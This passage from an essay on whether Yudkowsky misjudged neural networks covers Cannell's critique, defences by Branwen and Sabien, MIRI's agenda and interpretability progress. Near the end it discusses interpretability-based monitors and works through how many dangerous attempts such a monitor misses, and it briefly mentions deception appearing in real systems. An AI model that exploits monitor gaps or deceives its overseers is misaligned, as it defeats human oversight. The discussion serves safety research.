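Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, published in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, made the fullest case that Yudkowsky had misjudged neural networks. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky had taken from evolutionary psychology the idea that the mind is a messy collection of special-purpose programs, so he expected little from imitating the brain. Cannell wrote that MIRI then hired people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy, and ignored neuroscience and early deep learning. But in his account, general ability came from training large networks with a great deal of computing power, as his theory of the brain as a universal learner had predicted. He concluded that Yudkowsky had lost his bet, and that his forecast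 of human extinction deserved much less confidence.

The evidence that computing power mattered is strong. Cannell estimated that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations in 30 years, and that networks trained with that much computation already had much of human intelligence, though not all of it. But the networks needed far more experience than a person. Cannell estimated that people think at about 10 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly 10 billion in 30 years. By his figures, GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as many, and GPT-4 perhaps 1,000 times as many.

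Cannell also argued that training on text from the internet partly copies human minds, much as engineers can copy one network by training another on its inputs and outputs. He had therefore expected language models to share human quirks, such as trouble with multiplication. He thought this defeated Yudkowsky's argument that AI would be unaligned by default because most possible minds are nothing like ours, but did not think it showed that AI would be aligned by default.

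One defence of Yudkowsky is that networks are built mostly by training, which takes enormous amounts of data and computation because the training algorithm isn't based on an understanding of intelligence. On this view, he was right that building a mind without understanding it is inefficient. But an inefficient method can still succeed if computing power becomes cheap enough, and some people who forecast AI from computing power did well. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to equal humans in 40 years, which means 2028. Yudkowsky later gave Moravec's date as 2010, but a LessWrong commenter who checked the book found that 2010 was when Moravec expected a giant computer to match the brain's processing power.

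Cannell's conclusion about extinction is weaker. He argued that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, which leaves an AI little room to improve itself. The LessWrong user habryka replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. The success of neural networks doesn't rule out such a brain. Cannell himself considered AGI dangerous, and thought that if it caused extinction, it would probably do so by slowly outcompeting people economically.

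### Opacity and timing

Gwern Branwen, who had investigated the tank story, defended Yudkowsky in a LessWrong comment in 2023. Branwen argued that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work, that he had mainly objected to them as black boxes that would be extremely hard to make safe, and that they were still black boxes. Branwen concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong only about how soon they would succeed, and that nearly everyone on LessWrong who had looked at neural networks had made the same mistake.

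Branwen recalled that neural networks were astonishingly unimpressive in 2008. Even Schmidhuber, who promoted his group's work energetically, had little better to show than recognising handwritten digits. Branwen made an exception for Legg, who forecast human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Legg's forecast relied on trends in computing power, but also on neuroscience discoveries that later AI hardly used.

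A reader replied that neural networks had shown some promise, and described a lecture Hinton gave at Google in 2007. Hinton's network had layers that narrowed to a few dozen units and then widened again. It learned to compress images of handwritten characters into a short code and rebuild them from it. A small second network then learned to name each character from its code. Only the second network needed labels, so the first could train on far more data. The example supports both sides, since the method was a real advance but the task was still reading handwriting.

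Yudkowsky's own remarks are the main problem for Branwen's defence. Another LessWrong commenter proposed asking how likely Yudkowsky would have been to make each remark if he expected neural networks to work, and how likely if he didn't. The commenter cited the comparison with a voodoo doll, Yudkowsky's statement that he was "no fan of neurons", and a passage mocking someone who builds a brain-like network and waits for intelligence to emerge: "And nothing happens. Why should it?"

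If a sceptic would be three times as likely as a believer to make each of these three remarks, and the remarks were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the writer was a sceptic by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. They are not independent, because irritation with the same enthusiasts could have prompted all three, so the true figure is lower, though it still favours the critic.

Defenders replied that the networks of 2007 did not lead directly to modern ones. They said that fully connected networks scaled badly, and that most of the difficulty in building AlphaGo was in choosing the right architecture and getting enough computing power. The critic answered that nobody expects AGI from designs that have already failed, so the interesting question is whether the line of research was promising. One defender then conceded that the essays were evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement of what would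 work, though not necessarily against his judgement of what people could align.

The same defender suggested that even if Yudkowsky had foreseen the potential of neural networks, he would probably have kept quiet to avoid encouraging people to build them. The critic pointed out that Yudkowsky could have published a hash of his prediction, which is a short code computed from the text. A hash reveals almost nothing about the text, but once the text is released, anyone can use the hash to check that it existed when the hash was published. The critic argued that if such proof would have raised people's opinion of Yudkowsky's forecasting, its absence should lower their opinion a little. The defender preferred a scoring system that penalises people for wrong predictions but not for staying silent.

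Yudkowsky has admitted a narrower error. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he used to tell people that stacking more layers of transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, would not lead all the way to AGI. GPT-4 had gone further than he expected, and he said yes when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong. Transformers date from 2017, so he was not talking about his essays of 2007 and 2008. But the admission shows that his doubts about larger networks outlasted AlexNet, DQN and AlphaGo, which makes it harder to attribute his scepticism to how little networks could do in 2008.

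In a 2021 conversation, the researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether, between 2008 and 2015, he had predicted what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of much, and said his view of the future did not imply that he should know such things. He gave Amodei some credit for "something like an advance prediction", but still wasn't convinced that a GPT with 3 × 10^14 parameters, trained on 10^13 samples, would equal a person.

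### Research meant for any kind of AI

Yudkowsky himself defended MIRI by explaining the purpose of its research, in a blog comment that a reader later quoted in reply to Cannell. He wrote that one way to make progress on a very confusing problem is to list the deep obstacles and assume away all but one. MIRI picked the problem of how an AI can trust a modified version of itself, because any AI that can reason about itself ought to find this easy, yet nobody knew how to do it. MIRI's researchers knew that formal logic represents the real world badly, but they used it so that they could deal with one obstacle at a time. If this is right, they did not need to predict which kind of AI would succeed, and the success of neural networks does not show that they chose the wrong problems.

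MIRI's agenda supports this account, since Soares and Fallenstein made the same claim at the time. But a solution for an ideal system may not work in a neural network, so MIRI's researchers could have been neutral about methods in principle and still produced results that were useful for only some methods.

Around the start of 2026, a LessWrong commenter who had worked around machine learning since the 1990s made a related objection. MIRI's papers of the 2010s reminded them of Cyc, a long-running project to build AI from hand-written facts and logical rules. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for years and had a different approach. The commenter accepted the correction but still thought the work seemed "a bit 'off'".

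The commenter's deeper complaint was about people who expect the inner workings of intelligence to be mostly legible. Naive Bayes, the method Yudkowsky had compared to a small neural network, is legible enough when it filters spam, because each word adds its own evidence and a person can check the words one by one. But in speech or object recognition, the input is a huge array of numbers, and the program that turns it into probabilities for labels such as "apple" or "Coke can" always contains at least one large table of numbers that no one can read. The commenter thought anyone who put a camera and a gripper on a robot vacuum cleaner would learn this within a year.

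Comparing MIRI's agenda to Cyc is unfair because the agenda did not propose a design for an AI. The complaint about legibility applies better to *MIRI's Approach*, where Soares strongly expected that a programmer from the future could explain how an AGI builds its model of the world. No one can yet explain this for large language models.

### A chance to study neural networks early

Cannell accepted much of this defence. He agreed that MIRI had chosen its research to be more general than any particular route to AGI, and he thought this was a reasonable bet for at least one team to make, in case deep learning failed. But he said people could also see it as a missed opportunity to study neural networks and "the neuroscience of human alignment".

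This criticism does not depend on what Yudkowsky predicted. Some safety problems are common to all AI and others are specific to neural networks, so a group that works only on the first kind leaves the second to others. By 2015 neural networks were a serious candidate for AGI, and learning how to inspect and control them was likely to take years. Even someone who gave neural networks only a 30% chance of leading to AGI would have had good reason to want some safety researchers studying them.

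The best reply is that MIRI was tiny, and people such as Olah were already studying the insides of networks elsewhere. Wei Dai's point about reputation also applies, since MIRI's mathematicians had no obvious advantage in this work. No one knows how much early experiments on image classifiers would have helped with the much larger language models that came later.

Still, MIRI knew of suitable work, since Muehlhauser had written about early interpretability methods in 2013. It could have hired one person to follow that work without giving up its theoretical research. The criticism therefore seems right, but it applies at least as much to AI safety funders, who could have paid for a separate team.

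### The dispute over the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares revived the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The book is about neural networks, which they describe as "grown, not crafted".

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, wrote that the architecture and training of AI had changed completely since Yudkowsky's essays of 2008, but the core of MIRI's argument had not. She credited him with admitting that his long scepticism about neural networks was a mistake. She also thought that growing an AI might make it safer than MIRI supposed, because the most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. The philosopher William MacAskill also complained that the book paid too little attention to advances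 in deep learning.

Yarrow Bouchard quoted Collier's review in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard claimed that Yudkowsky had still favoured symbolic AI over deep learning in 2015 or 2016 and had never explained why he changed his mind. Another commenter replied by quoting Yudkowsky's 2008 dismissal of GOFAI. In January 2026 Bouchard looked up the old Facebook exchanges behind the claim, found that important details were wrong and asked readers to treat the recollection as unreliable.

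Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal view, replied that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". Sabien argued that any system able to end all wars or invent ways to extend life would be very hard to make safe, because it is far easier to build a powerful system that doesn't care about people than one that does. This would be true, Sabien said, even if the builders understood every part of the machine, and deep learning makes the problem worse because nobody designs the parts. Yudkowsky had made some wrong guesses about methods, but in Sabien's view they did not affect the conclusion. Sabien compared this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, because people can't predict its moves but can be confident that it will win.

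A critic answered that the book predicts that everyone will die, not just that superintelligence is hard to make safe, and that such a specific forecast has to rest on details of how real AI works. An AI might be unsafe without killing everybody, for example, or might make a deal with people. Sabien replied that problems MIRI had warned about for years, including deception and brittle substitutes for intended goals, were now appearing in real systems.

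Sabien is right that an argument about superintelligence need not depend on how people build it. But people trust Stockfish to win because it has already beaten many opponents, and superintelligence has no such record. Sabien also allowed that the architecture matters if only some architectures make reliable alignment possible. This is a large exception, since much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether people can align the AI they actually build. Collier's point about human writing is relevant to that question, though a system can learn what people value without sharing those values, as Soares had argued in 2015.

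Some critics also cite Yudkowsky's old forecasts as a reason to discount his current ones. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* focused on the negative side of his record because newer members of the effective altruism community often didn't know about it. Its author had planned to say that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but was not sure this claim was defensible. A poor record is a good reason not to adopt someone's probabilities on trust, but it matters less to readers who can assess the arguments themselves.

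Sabien also called MIRI's work on agent foundations, which grew out of the 2014 agenda, "a slam dunk at the time" and said it supplied ideas that people still use to discuss agency. In Sabien's view, a large MIRI research effort in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. MIRI focused mainly on technical research until about 2022, and it now spends most of its effort warning the public and trying to persuade governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

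### How the opacity objection stands

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2008 chapter that neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent. Researchers have since learned a good deal about what happens inside them, and some LessWrong users object when he says that people have no idea how AI works. They point to papers that partly explain particular networks and show how to control them in detail. Others reply that people understand these models less than almost anything else they have built. Branwen quoted Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, who said in 2023 that "we do not know what deep learning neural networks do".

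In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The company's interpretability team was therefore turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable, and tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

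Cannell had suggested such translation to Sotala in 2015. It has turned out to be practical, but Sotala's doubt about whether anyone could trust the translations still applies. A fluent translation can be wrong, and people have no complete account of the model to check it against.

A useful monitor may still be a poor main defence. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 95% of these attempts and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless tasks. In 10 million tasks, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 dangerous attempts and misses 5. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings are real. This is far better than no monitor if each attempt does limited damage, but it isn't good enough if one missed attempt could be catastrophic.

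The factual part of Yudkowsky's objection has therefore held up well. Neural networks are less opaque than they were in 2008, but nobody can understand a large one well enough to verify its goals. His stronger claim, that this makes them unsuitable for building a safe AI, remains unproven. He assumed the AI would rewrite itself, whereas companies train and test successive models and can use partial evidence from monitors to catch some mistakes. Nobody knows yet whether that will be enough for systems much more capable than people.

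The objection also counts against neural networks in particular only if a more transparent kind of AI could do the same things, and nobody has built one. If the commenter who brought up Cyc is right that any AI able to see and hear must contain parts that no one can read, opacity is a reason to delay powerful AI of every kind until people understand it better, which is close to what MIRI now recommends.
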